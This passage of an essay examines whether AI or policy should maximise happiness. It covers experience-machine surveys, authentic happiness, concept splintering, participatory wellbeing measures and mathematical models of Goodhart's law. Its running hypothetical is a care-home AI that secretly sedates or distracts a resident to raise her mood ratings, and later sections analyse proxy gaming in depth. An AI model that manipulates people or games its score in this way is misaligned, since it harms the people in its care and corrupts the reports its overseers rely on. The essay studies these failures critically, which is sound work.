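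Some of the apparent preference for reality may be a wish to stay with family and friends. In Weijers's 2018 survey of 140 American adults, 42 percent thought it would be best for them to accept a place in an experience machine. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68 percent of this group would accept. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered a pill instead of a machine in 2018, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. The pill is closer than the machine to Ruth's teatime sedative, because it leaves people among their friends and changes only how life feels.

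Nozick assumed that "we" would refuse, and these experiments give good reason to doubt it. When the machine offers much more pleasure and the story is reasonably fair, people divide fairly evenly. This is a problem for an argument that needs almost everybody to agree, but less of a problem for the view that people should decide for themselves. If half the residents would welcome a happiness pill and the other half would hate the idea, the home has to ask each of them. None of these surveys included a question about whether it would be all right to plug in someone who had said no.

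### Choosing the less happy option

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a simpler case against the idea that only happiness counts. In his 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock expected that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace real discovery because they would be much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be more fun, but said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it.

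Yudkowsky accepts that we tend to do what makes us happy. But he argues that a consequence of an action need not be the reason for it, and that we can value something both for its own sake and for the pleasure it brings. To reduce all values to happiness, one must show that happiness is the only consequence that matters in every decision, not just the most important one. Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill shows that happiness is not all that matters to him, though he might be unusual.

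Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked about everyday choices in surveys of 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University. One question was about a choice between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours' sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. Other scenarios involved a choice between a cheap flat and a short commute, or between a practical career and one the student felt passionate about.

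The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. In the other 17 percent of cases, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them less happy. HM Treasury may be right that people often misjudge what will make them happy, but such mistakes cannot explain these choices, because the comparison is with people's own forecasts.

Random mistakes would tend to go in both directions, but most of these mismatches between choice and expected happiness went in one. Among students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, 23 percent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the better-paid job, and only 1 percent did the opposite. In the career question, 35 percent expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical path, against 3 percent the other way round. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, mismatches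 in both directions totalled only 5 percent.

To find out what people were giving up happiness for, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Among people with the same expected happiness, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status best explained their choices. Money also counted for more in people's choices than in their predictions of happiness. In a small pilot, the researchers asked about a world with or without the freedoms that women have gained in recent decades. Of the people who chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, most chose the one with those freedoms.

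Some of these motives are more admirable than others, and the psychologist Christopher Hsee has interpreted similar gaps as mistakes. He argues that people give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how an option will feel. But only 7 percent of the students said that any gap in their own answers was a mistake, although 23 percent thought they would regret one.

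The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the differences. When separate groups answered them, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. Happiness was also by far the best single predictor of choice, explaining 38 percent of the variation in the students' choices. Adding the eleven other aspects raised this only to 41 percent. Among the Denver patients, the mismatch rate was 11 percent for questions about life satisfaction and 17 percent for questions about happiness, which is a point in favour of the measure that Layard and De Neve prefer.

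But the average covers both small and large decisions. Expected happiness explained 56 percent of the variation in the choice between the apple and the orange, but only 24 percent in the choice of career, where adding the other aspects raised the total to 37 percent. A system that used predicted happiness to choose for people would usually pick the fruit they wanted, but it would go against their wishes more often on decisions like a career, where they have most reason to want a say.

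### When a contented answer counts

Yudkowsky also cares about how people come to be happy. He would think less of a future that some "external puppet master" had arranged for people, even if they never found out. The philosopher Wayne Sumner built a similar concern into a theory of wellbeing in *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996). Sumner is not a desire theorist, and as Rowland notes, he is one of the philosophers who distrust our reactions to Nozick's machine. He thinks wellbeing consists in being happy with one's life, provided that this happiness is authentic.

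Sumner calls happiness authentic if it is both informed and autonomous. It is informed if the person is not missing facts that would change how she feels about her life, and autonomous if she judges her life by her own values, not ones she was manipulated into holding. A report of satisfaction is good evidence of wellbeing only if it meets both conditions, although Sumner presumes that people are right about their own lives until there is reason for doubt. Unlike Nozick, he lets the person decide how much the truth matters. If the deceived artist would be just as satisfied after learning what the critics really thought, the deception does not count against his wellbeing.

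Sedated Ruth, who gives her day a 9, fails both conditions. She does not know about the drug, and she would have objected if she had known. Telling her at seven o'clock, while she is still sedated, would not put this right, so the home would have to wait until the drug had worn off. Her 9 is no evidence that her life is going well, but it does not show that her life is going badly either, so the home needs a better way to find out.

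The case is harder if the system has gently distracted Ruth for months. She is alert, remembers her sister and says she would rather chat with the carers at six. Suppose somebody tells her what the system did. If she is furious and reaches for the telephone, her earlier contentment was not informed. If she does not mind, her contentment passes that test, but the system has still shaped the wishes by which she judges its work. It did so by keeping the calls out of her mind, without giving her any reason to stop them, so her satisfaction is probably not autonomous.

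A carer could instead tell Ruth openly that she seems upset after most calls, and suggest ringing only on Sundays. If Ruth thinks it over and agrees, her later satisfaction counts, even though the carer has changed Ruth's mind as surely as the system did. Many cases fall between these two, because everyone gets their values partly from parents, friends and advertisements. Applying Sumner's condition requires some way to tell such influence from manipulation. The same difficulty arises for people who have adapted to deprivation. In all these cases one has to know how a person came to be satisfied, which a rating from 0 to 10 does not record.

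This is a practical reason to ask people before changing them. Consent does not guarantee authenticity, since Ruth could agree because of a lie. But if the home tells her the truth and asks her first, she answers before the system has altered her wishes.

### Ill-informed wishes

The most common objection is that people often want things that are bad for them. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), a paper on predicting how videos affect people's emotions, gives the example of someone who follows their preferences by browsing social media all day and may be no better off for it, at the time or later. It also quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who used to think that we should satisfy preferences and now favours pleasure. Singer asks whether we should count a very angry person's momentary wish to hit somebody. That wish is easy to exclude because authority over one's own life does not include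 hitting others, but it is harder to exclude an angry person's wish to resign from a job they love.

Desire theorists usually reply that only informed preferences count. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have wellbeing, describes a view on which something is good for you if an idealised version of yourself, who knew all the relevant facts, would advise you to want it. This adviser's answer is sometimes obvious. If Ruth asks for grapefruit juice without knowing that it interacts dangerously with her tablets, her informed preference is almost certainly not to drink it. A carer who takes the glass away is helping her to get what she wants, and can check this by telling her about the interaction.

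It is much less obvious what a fully informed Ruth would want to do about her calls. The home could show her a chart of her low ratings after a year of quarrels. It could play her a recording of an evening when she and her sister laughed for half an hour, or tell her that nobody else rings her sister. All of this might be true, and each fact could influence her choice differently. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, how vividly to present them and how long she should have to think.

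Somebody also has to decide which of Ruth's traits the idealised Ruth should keep. Her loyalty and her stubbornness both affect what she wants. A less stubborn Ruth might advise giving up the calls, but one as stubborn as the real Ruth probably wouldn't. Treating stubbornness as an error to correct is a judgement about what Ruth ought to be like, and more information about the calls can't settle it. Nobody can ask the idealised Ruth whether they have got her right, so an official who thinks the calls are bad for Ruth can easily conclude that she would agree if she understood. An AI system that optimised an estimate of her informed preferences would likewise be optimising a proxy, and might score well while the real Ruth protested.

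Informed preferences still give a reason to inform people. The home can tell Ruth what it has noticed, give her time, ask her again and then accept her answer. For someone who wants to resign in a rage, it may be enough to suggest waiting until morning, because the decision is then made by the actual person rather than a hypothetical, better-informed one. People may also want help against their own impulses. Benjamin and colleagues asked some respondents which option they would want themselves to choose, and in 28 percent of cases this differed from what they thought they would actually choose. A resident who asks the staff to lock up his whisky wants this kind of help. When they refuse him a glass at midnight, they override one of his preferences in favour of another that he himself ranked higher.

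Some people will know the facts, take their time and still choose what makes them miserable. A desire theorist has to say that such a person is doing well as long as they get what they want, which is hard to believe of someone who is wretched every day. Sumner avoids this problem because in his theory nobody who is deeply dissatisfied with their life has high wellbeing. Those who defend only Ruth's authority avoid it too, because they can admit that she is choosing badly and still insist that the home may do no more than try to persuade her. The drawback of their view is that some people will be unhappier than if somebody had overruled them.

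Putting preferences first also gives little guidance about residents who can no longer form or express a settled wish. A man with advanced dementia may have said years ago that he never wanted to live in a care home, and he may now seem cheerful there on most days. He cannot tell the staff whether his earlier wish or his present mood should count, so they have to judge for him.

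## The case that the meaning of happiness must stay open to human judgement

The staff have to decide what happiness means for someone with dementia before they can judge whether the man is happy. He enjoys the singing at four o'clock and has forgotten it by five. Whether he has had a happy day depends partly on whether enjoyment he has forgotten counts, and they cannot settle that by watching him more closely.

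Some people think that someone has to decide what counts as happiness before anyone can ask how to maximise it. They see that decision as partly a value judgement, and new situations keep reopening it. If a formula or a piece of software fixes the answer in advance, it will sooner or later be applied to a case its makers never considered.

### A word for things that usually go together

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests why this happens in *Reward splintering for AI design*. He treats happiness as a label for a bundle of features that tend to occur together. A happy person feels that life is good, smiles, says "I am happy" in surveys and has chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine at work in the brain. Other features are so constant that nobody thinks to mention them, such as being alive and remaining the same person from one day to the next.

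When the features we associate with a word always occur together, it hardly matters which of them we mean by it. It matters once some occur without the others, which Armstrong calls splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates this with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because anyone whose heart had stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced, and someone whose heart had stopped could be alive and active the next day. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. We now generally mean brain death, and if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains, we will have to decide again what death means.

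Different measures of happiness already disagree about which countries are happiest. Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) reports that Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives between the worst and the best possible. Latin American countries lead when the question is about positive emotion, and African countries when it is about meaning. Australia does very well when the measure is low rates of depression. The essay warns against dismissing happiness as a concept on these grounds, and the measures may well agree about many individual people. But a government that wanted to copy the world's happiest country would have to choose a measure first. A system that optimises happiness will face this problem more often than someone who only studies it, because the system searches for extreme cases.

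### Frozen faces, lost memories and a cheerful program

People with frozen face muscles cannot smile, but Armstrong has no doubt that they can be happy. We value happiness as an inner state and smiles only as a sign of it, so when a person's smile and feelings don't match, we care about the feelings.

Armstrong also imagines a simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever. It has one of the usual features of happiness and lacks the rest. We could stretch the word to cover it, but Armstrong would invent a separate term, such as "simple algorithmic happiness".

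People with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, are a harder case. They may laugh at a joke as heartily as anyone, but they lack the continuity of experience that we normally assume a happy person has. Armstrong is inclined to broaden the definition of happiness to include them, though he regards this as a judgement call.

A hedonist could object that most of this confuses happiness with the evidence for it. Happiness is pleasant feeling, smiles and survey answers are signs of it, and the program presumably feels nothing. This answers the cases of the frozen faces and the program well enough, but it helps less with the amnesia. If happiness is a sum of pleasant moments, people lose none of it by forgetting them. But if it is satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which Layard and De Neve prefer to measure, somebody who cannot remember the last three years may be unable to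 have it. Both are serious accounts of happiness, and the staff could not use a brain scan to decide which one to apply to the man with dementia.

### What falls outside the definition

When a word is used only to describe, where best to draw its boundary depends on what one is studying. Armstrong points out that nationality is a key concept for understanding history and eye colour is not, while the reverse is true in genetics. A psychologist might get a tidier theory by putting people with amnesia in their own category, and doing so would not leave them worse off.

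This changes when the word is used to set a goal. Suppose the care home's system has to maximise happiness, and its designers have decided that only remembered pleasure counts. The man's enjoyment of the singing would add nothing to the score, so it could be, in Armstrong's phrase, "freely sacrificed to other goals". The system could cancel the singing to free a carer for residents who will remember the attention. A definition that is too broad would also be dangerous. If the printed words "I am happy" counted, the system could raise the total far more easily by running a million copies of the program than by looking after forty old people.

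Whoever defines the goal therefore decides whose experiences matter, and a definition's usefulness for science doesn't help with that decision. Armstrong suggests first asking why we care about happiness, which settles the case of the smiles. For questions this doesn't settle, he appeals to our preferences about our own values, such as wanting them to be consistent and simple and to respect the individual. Where these preferences conflict, he would accept that there are several legitimate ways to extend the concept and act on a cautious mixture of them. He also outlines how an AI system could detect splintering and ask people for advice.

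Armstrong, however, wants an advanced system to keep extending the concept by itself once humans can no longer give it useful guidance. Someone can therefore accept his account of happiness and still deny that humans must always decide what it means. The argument that they should, which is as much about power as about meaning, comes mainly from people who study how governments measure wellbeing.

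### Who decides what wellbeing is

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, start from the idea that wellbeing is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They use the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's definition, in which facts guide the use of a thick concept, applying it supports conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values determine which cases it covers. Parents who wonder whether their child is well look at how the child behaves and act if something seems wrong, but they need some idea of what is good for children to know what to look for. Happiness in the narrow sense of pleasant feeling may be more purely descriptive, but it too becomes evaluative when somebody uses it to measure how well people's lives are going.

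Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers have three options with such a concept:

- They can drop the evaluation and use the word as a technical term, as economists do with "cost of living".
- They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it.
- They can leave the judgement to a legitimate political process that takes account of the people whose lives the research may affect.

Highly theoretical work can use technical terms without harm, as physics does with Newton's mass, which may not be what people ordinarily mean by the word. But officials who read that a policy raises "wellbeing" will take the word in its everyday sense, so researchers whose work is close to policy cannot disclaim responsibility for how others use it. Researchers may reasonably make the value judgement about what counts as wellbeing themselves if their result holds on any definition. Otherwise, Alexandrova and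 Fabian think this takes "some hubris", because no definition is clearly the best and many different people know something about what makes a life go well.

Their main argument for a political process is that a definition of wellbeing can give some people power over others. British research found that mental illness had the strongest influence on life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. Acting on that advice moves money away from other services, and it can become coercive if therapy is made a condition of unemployment benefit. Someone who might lose their income because of how researchers defined wellbeing has a claim to a say in the definition, however eminent the philosophers the researchers cite.

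Layard and De Neve would answer that life satisfaction is already a democratic measure. Alexandrova and Fabian consider this kind of defence democratic only in a formal sense, because nobody asked the respondents whether satisfaction with life is what they mean by wellbeing, or whether a number can express it. Alexandrova and Fabian make a similar complaint about Nussbaum, who drew up her own list of ten capabilities. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that life satisfaction is a bad measure, because people might well choose it if asked. An elected government could add that voters have authorised it to make such choices, although people who vote in a general election consent only very indirectly to a survey question.

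### Thriving on very little money

As an alternative, Alexandrova and Fabian propose co-production, in which the people affected share the power and responsibility to define a concept and develop measures of it. They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that issues emergency grants and helps people claim welfare benefits. Turn2us wanted to know what thriving means to people in financial hardship, so it could tell whether its work was helping them thrive.

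An opening survey drew 1,550 responses from people who had used the charity's services. The charity then formed a working group of four people who had lived through financial hardship, five members of its staff and three academics. The mix was deliberate, because people who have been short of money know how it affects a life, staff know what one can reasonably ask of a desperate applicant, and academics know the theories and the technical requirements of a scale. Members interviewed one another in 23 interviews, and everyone spoke to at least one person from each of the other groups. The academics picked out themes, which the whole group debated until it agreed. Twelve more people with experience of hardship then criticised the result at a workshop, and the charity surveyed its users again about the final report. The project paid participants the London living wage for their time.

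The group pictured thriving as a tree. The roots are material needs such as food, housing and health, and the soil is justice, including freedom from racism and domestic violence. The trunk and branches stand for finding out what sort of life suits you, which takes time and some room for mistakes. One man had discovered a love of painting and acting in a homeless shelter, after an unfulfilling career as a sales executive. The leaves and flowers are signs that life is going well: strong relationships, control over your life, growing skill, a sense of purpose and feeling at peace with yourself.

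In the discussions, people with experience of hardship said very little about pleasure or life satisfaction, and rarely mentioned even happiness. In the opening survey, however, respondents ranked overall life satisfaction third, after a sense of meaning and freedom from anxiety, though they gave good moods a low priority. One participant had reason to distrust satisfaction ratings because, as Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) recount in *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, she had once thought of the domestic abuse she suffered as normal and not as something to be dissatisfied about. She could draw on her own life to make the same point about adaptation as Sen and Nussbaum.

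The study shows that co-production is possible and can produce something no standard index contains. It is weaker evidence of what people in hardship generally think. Turn2us recruited participants from a list of people interested in this kind of work, and only 17 people answered the closing survey, most of whom liked the report. One of the academics sorted the themes with existing theories of wellbeing in mind. Much of the tree's foliage matches a well-known psychological theory in which autonomy, competence and relationships are basic needs, so some of the foliage may have come from the academics.

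The project also ended without a finished measure. The group thought questionnaires about capabilities were too long for someone in urgent need, and the charity had found that standard wellbeing questions barely registered the effects of its help. One of the more promising candidates was a single question about whether people have the time, space and resources to plan for the future.

### The planner and the citizen

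Fabian and colleagues extend the criticism to wellbeing policy as a whole. They argue that most proposals, including the Treasury's WELLBY, adopt the viewpoint of the social planner, an imaginary benevolent official in economic theory who stands outside society, chooses a quantity to maximise and ranks policies by how much of it each pound buys. From this viewpoint, people are "receptacles of utility" who play no part in improving their own lives. Fabian and colleagues cite psychologists who noted that smoking seems to go with lower wellbeing and reasoned that cigarette taxes might therefore make smokers happier, without suggesting that anyone ask the smokers.

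A planner who stands outside society can also forget that people react to being managed. One study found that happier call-centre workers were more productive. But if workers see a wellbeing programme as a ploy to get more work out of them, it may make them less happy and less productive.

Fabian and colleagues prefer to start from what they call the citizen perspective, in which the people affected help define wellbeing, measure it and decide what to do. This can reveal things a central office would be unlikely to consider. In one project, Indigenous groups emphasised how good the fishing had recently been at local water holes. The planner's methods, such as randomised trials, are still useful. Many people believed that a programme called "scared straight" kept young offenders away from crime, until a randomised trial showed that it had the opposite effect. Talking to its supporters would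 probably not have revealed this.

The citizen perspective differs from giving each person what they want. Ruth can decide for herself whether to ring her sister, but she cannot decide alone what the owners should record every evening about all forty residents. The residents, carers and owners could discuss that together. They might decide that a good week includes contact with family even when it is upsetting, or that nobody should score the home on residents' moods at seven o'clock. If the others rejected Ruth's view of the rating, she could still ring her sister. She might also change her mind during the discussion, an opportunity the planner's survey does not give her.

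### Flourishing that users define for themselves

In May 2026, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic applied similar ideas to AI. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe that most work on aligning AI with human aims tries to prevent harm. They want systems that remain safe but also support human flourishing. They insist that this flourishing be "user-authored", meaning that individuals and communities should remain able to decide which goals a system pursues for them.

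The demand is meant to prevent paternalism. A system built to help people flourish might contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push its users towards a narrow set of values and justify this as kindness. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, a user authorises the system to help align their immediate actions with their deeper goals, much as one resident asked the staff to lock up his whisky. In technocratic imposition, somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Stopping Ruth's calls because they lower her ratings would be imposition, even if her evenings improved.

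Ruan and colleagues propose making flourishing a governing objective function. Laukkonen and colleagues also want the people affected to help define flourishing, but they warn that training a system towards a single proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the flourishing it is meant to serve, since a flourishing life can include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering. They want systems that can represent several conceptions of the good, express uncertainty and make trade-offs explicit, so that people remain responsible for the choice.

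Laukkonen and colleagues propose a research programme, parts of which are in tension. It also calls for metrics of flourishing that machines can use, and for short-term signs that predict long-term wellbeing, such as a user's growing sense of autonomy. A system trained on those signs could learn to make users feel more autonomous without giving them more autonomy. The researchers would also like models to resist a user's passing wishes, when needed, if these conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. They leave open when a system may do this based on its own assessment of what is good for someone, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Charges of paternalism usually depend on those questions, so "user-authored" describes an aim more than a method.

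### Comparability, capture and cost

A finance minister choosing between a road and a therapy service needs a common measure, which a local indicator such as fishing at the water hole can't provide. Fabian and colleagues accept much of this. They think the planner is better placed to handle matters such as national statistics and defence, while participation suits local policy, decisions with serious consequences for the people affected, and cases where individual and collective interests diverge. They also hope to build national measures from local ones by finding the items that many places share.

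Even standard ratings are less comparable than they look. Americans and Danes report different levels of satisfaction with their finances, but Fabian and colleagues cite a study in which the difference disappeared once researchers used descriptions of imaginary people to put everyone's answers on a common scale. The minister still needs a common measure, but has reason to use it carefully. A local definition can at least show what the national figure leaves out.

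The worry about capture is more serious, because participation often goes wrong. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that it can become a box-ticking exercise or a form of public relations, and that special interests can hijack it. When Britain's statistics office held a national consultation on what matters to people, officials relied on boxes that experts had labelled in advance and almost entirely overlooked the answers people wrote in their own words. In many rich countries, well-organised residents use local consultation to block new housing. AI companies also make the final decision themselves when they consult the public. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its rules for model behaviour in response, but rejected some of the respondents' proposals as too risky.

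Payment, an independent chair and a public record of what happened to each suggestion can reduce these problems, but co-production is slow and expensive, and lay participants may produce a technically poor scale. Alexandrova and Fabian accept some loss of technical quality because the experts' standards involve judgement too. In health research, for example, statisticians sometimes delete a question that patients consider crucial to their quality of life because the answers have the wrong statistical properties. A bigger problem for the care home is that the man with dementia cannot take part. If the other residents decide that only remembered pleasures matter, the procedure will have been fair to everyone except him. Somebody has to speak for him, and a few protections, such as a minimum of attention for every resident, should probably not depend on what the group decides.

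### Whether an open meaning permits anything

Keeping the meaning of happiness open does not let a government or company call anything by that name. Armstrong agrees that there is no "true essence of human value" to discover, but he thinks we can often tell a reasonable extension of a concept from a bad one. In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, he explains that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor, as inertial mass did after the theory of relativity. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and our sensation of hot and cold. Happiness probably has several defensible successors too, but nobody who remembers why we cared about happiness would extend it to the program that prints "I am happy". Laukkonen and colleagues also reject the idea that a system should satisfy any preference whatever, and suggest anchoring AI systems to values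 that recur in many cultures, such as bodily safety and the ability to form relationships.

Armstrong's favourite example of a good extension is the path from the American declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He sees a fairly straight line between them, even though votes for women contradicted what the declaration's writers had intended. The example is a good one, but we call the extension a success by the standards of people who grew up with it. An opponent of votes for women in 1800 would have called it a corruption of the original idea. We trust the later judgement partly because people reached it through a long public argument in which women took part and opponents could answer back.

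That kind of argument depends on people still being able to object. If the care home's system had been putting sedatives in everyone's tea for a year, the residents might vote unanimously that happiness means being calm. Their vote would be no better evidence than the rating of 9 Ruth gave under sedation.

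## When maximising a proxy lowers what it stands for

A year of secret sedation is an extreme case, and a supporter of measuring wellbeing could fairly reply that a competent home would notice much sooner and correct the rating. Ruth's story shows that maximising a proxy can go wrong, but not how often it will. If failures are rare, a government can pursue a wellbeing index and repair it now and then, but if proxies normally fail when pushed hard enough, no fixed index is safe as a goal, however carefully its designers chose it. Several researchers have used simple mathematical models to find out which is closer to the truth.

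### Everything the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of features, each with a number attached. For the care home, the list might include comfort, safety, friendship and the residents' control over their own day. They make four assumptions:

- True value goes up whenever one feature goes up and the others stay the same.
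- Resources are limited, and having more of any feature uses up more of them.
- Each feature has a lower bound, the least of it that there can be.
- The proxy goes up with each of the features it includes, but it omits at least one.

A robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as resources allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature has fallen to its lower bound. To see why, suppose the proxy omits friendship and the residents still have some. The robot could cut friendship slightly and spend the freed staff time on comfort. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy is not yet at its maximum. The same argument applies until there is no friendship left to cut.

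Comfort and friendship may well have risen and fallen together in the home's old records. When the robot maximises comfort, friendship falls because the robot treats it purely as a source of spare resources. This happens whatever search method the robot uses, even if it has no hostility to friendship.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that ranks posts. The designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of the four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and community wellbeing even harder. If no feature can fall below zero, the best ranking gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 each to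 revenue and engagement quality and nothing to the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, which started from a ranking with plenty of diversity and community wellbeing, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell whichever features went into the proxy.

The most doubtful assumption is that more of one feature always leaves less for the others. Residents with friends tend to be in a better mood, so a system that maximises mood will often protect friendships too. Layard relies on connections like this when he says that other goods owe their value to happiness. But the system protects a friendship only while it improves mood, and Ruth's calls to her sister don't improve hers. Once a home has made the improvements that help with everything, more of one feature usually does mean less of another, and the theorem then applies.

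### Happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth works through a smaller example. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is x + y, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each further point of either feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best plan is to split the resources equally. Then 2^x = 10, which makes x and y about 3.32 each and true value about 6.64.

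Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so a planner maximises happiness alone. Beauty falls to zero, where it still uses 1 unit because 2^0 = 1. That leaves 19 units for happiness, so happiness and true value both end at about 4.25. The table shows one route there from (3, 3), which uses only 16 of the 20 units.

| Happiness x | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
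| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The planner first spends the spare resources on happiness, which is a real improvement. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty, and the last quarter-point gain reduces it by two points. A planner who looks only at the first column sees progress in every row.

If people start from (2, 2), where true value is 4, the planner ends up in the same corner, at 4.25, and people are slightly better off. So a crude proxy can help where people have little of anything, because they have less to lose. A village short of both food and leisure might gain from an official who cared only about food.

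### When an incomplete index does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a condition, compactness, under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. Compactness requires that, for every level of true value, the set of states that reach at least that level within the resource limit is closed and bounded, ignoring the lower bounds on features. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or produces a bad result.

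Neth's first objection is that compactness does not guarantee any harm. The world of happiness and beauty satisfies this condition, yet the planner who starts from (2, 2) makes things better, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the planner would raise happiness to about 4.32 and lower true value to about −5.68. The theorem describes what would happen if the omitted features could get bad enough, which may not be possible in a given case.

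His other objection is that compactness rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. On such a view, every feasible state, however extreme, is at least as good as that limit, so the set is unbounded. But a lower limit on true value need not change how states rank. The planner would reach the same state as before, and it would still be much worse than the best one.

Neth suggests two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot then lead to a best state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if people now have more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave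 people worse off than if nobody had tried to help. The world of happiness and beauty satisfies both conditions starting from (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance starting from (2, 2).

Someone who doubts that wellbeing comes in units can still accept either condition. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that we can say which states are worse than today's.

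A wellbeing index might combine income, health and mood but leave out autonomy, or how far people run their own lives. Minimal Balance implies that maximising this index will not produce the best possible society if that society includes at least some autonomy. This is probably true, but a government could dismiss it, since none of its past policies produced the best possible society either. More seriously, Actual Balance implies that if people now have some autonomy, and no gain in income, health or mood would make up for having none, maximising the index will eventually make their lives worse than they are today. This condition is plausible in a prosperous democracy, and in a care home where Ruth can still decide whom to telephone. It is much less plausible where people are starving, and it fails where they have no autonomy left to lose.

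Hedonists think autonomy matters only as a means to happiness, but even they care about things that happiness surveys leave out, such as the happiness of people too ill to answer, or of today's respondents in twenty years. Layard's own theory therefore gives him reason to worry about Actual Balance. The condition holds for his preferred measure too if people too ill to answer are fairly happy now, and a society that abandoned them to raise everyone else's ratings would be worse than ours.

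In this model, the thresholds that Ruan and colleagues propose raise the lower bounds. If a law kept beauty at 2 or above, the planner who started from (3, 3) would have to stop at (4, 2), where true value is 6, and nothing would be lost. A threshold can prevent a disaster even if nobody knows how to weigh beauty against happiness. But enforcing the law requires measuring beauty, which the planner left out because it was hard to measure.

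Neth also shows how to calculate the value of better measurement. Maximising happiness alone loses about 2.4 points of true value compared with the best state, so a complete measure is worth having if developing and using it would reduce true value by less than that. Compared with the status quo, maximising happiness alone loses 1.75 points when starting from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

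The theorem about omitted features does not require the things in the proxy to be good, so it also covers proxies with no value of their own. Suppose the home cares only about happiness but counts smiles, and increasing either takes staff time. The system then spends all the staff time on producing smiles, and happiness falls to its minimum.

### How often a high score is an error

Other researchers leave out features and treat the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + e. They imagine choosing among a great many options by M and steadily raising the minimum score. The effect on G then depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

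Adult heights have a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, and nobody is three times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, because a few people own many thousands of times the average. If ten strangers own a billion pounds between them, one of them almost certainly owns most of it. Similarly, if a proxy's errors have a heavy tail and the goal does not, an enormous score almost certainly comes from an enormous error.

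El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the score no longer carries information about the goal among the top options, so stricter selection is useless, and strong when the correlation among those options turns negative, so stricter selection does harm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which has a light tail, the law is very weak. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, the score stays informative until selection reaches roughly the best option in fifty billion. With heavy-tailed errors and the same correlation, selecting more strictly than the top 14 percent can already be counterproductive. Picking safely from the top 1 percent would then require a correlation of about 0.99995, which no survey of happiness will reach.

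How bad the outcome gets depends on whether the errors are independent of the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of a bounded goal and independent heavy-tailed errors, the goal rises, falls sharply, and ends up at the level a random choice would give. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for AI models trained on human feedback, where some models can score arbitrarily high and be no more useful than the model before training. The optimisation would be wasted, but people would be no worse off than without it.

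When a measure's errors depend on the goal, maximising the measure can leave people much worse off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors, so the goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even if they are linked. But in their example with heavy-tailed errors, large errors occur with low values of the goal, so maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

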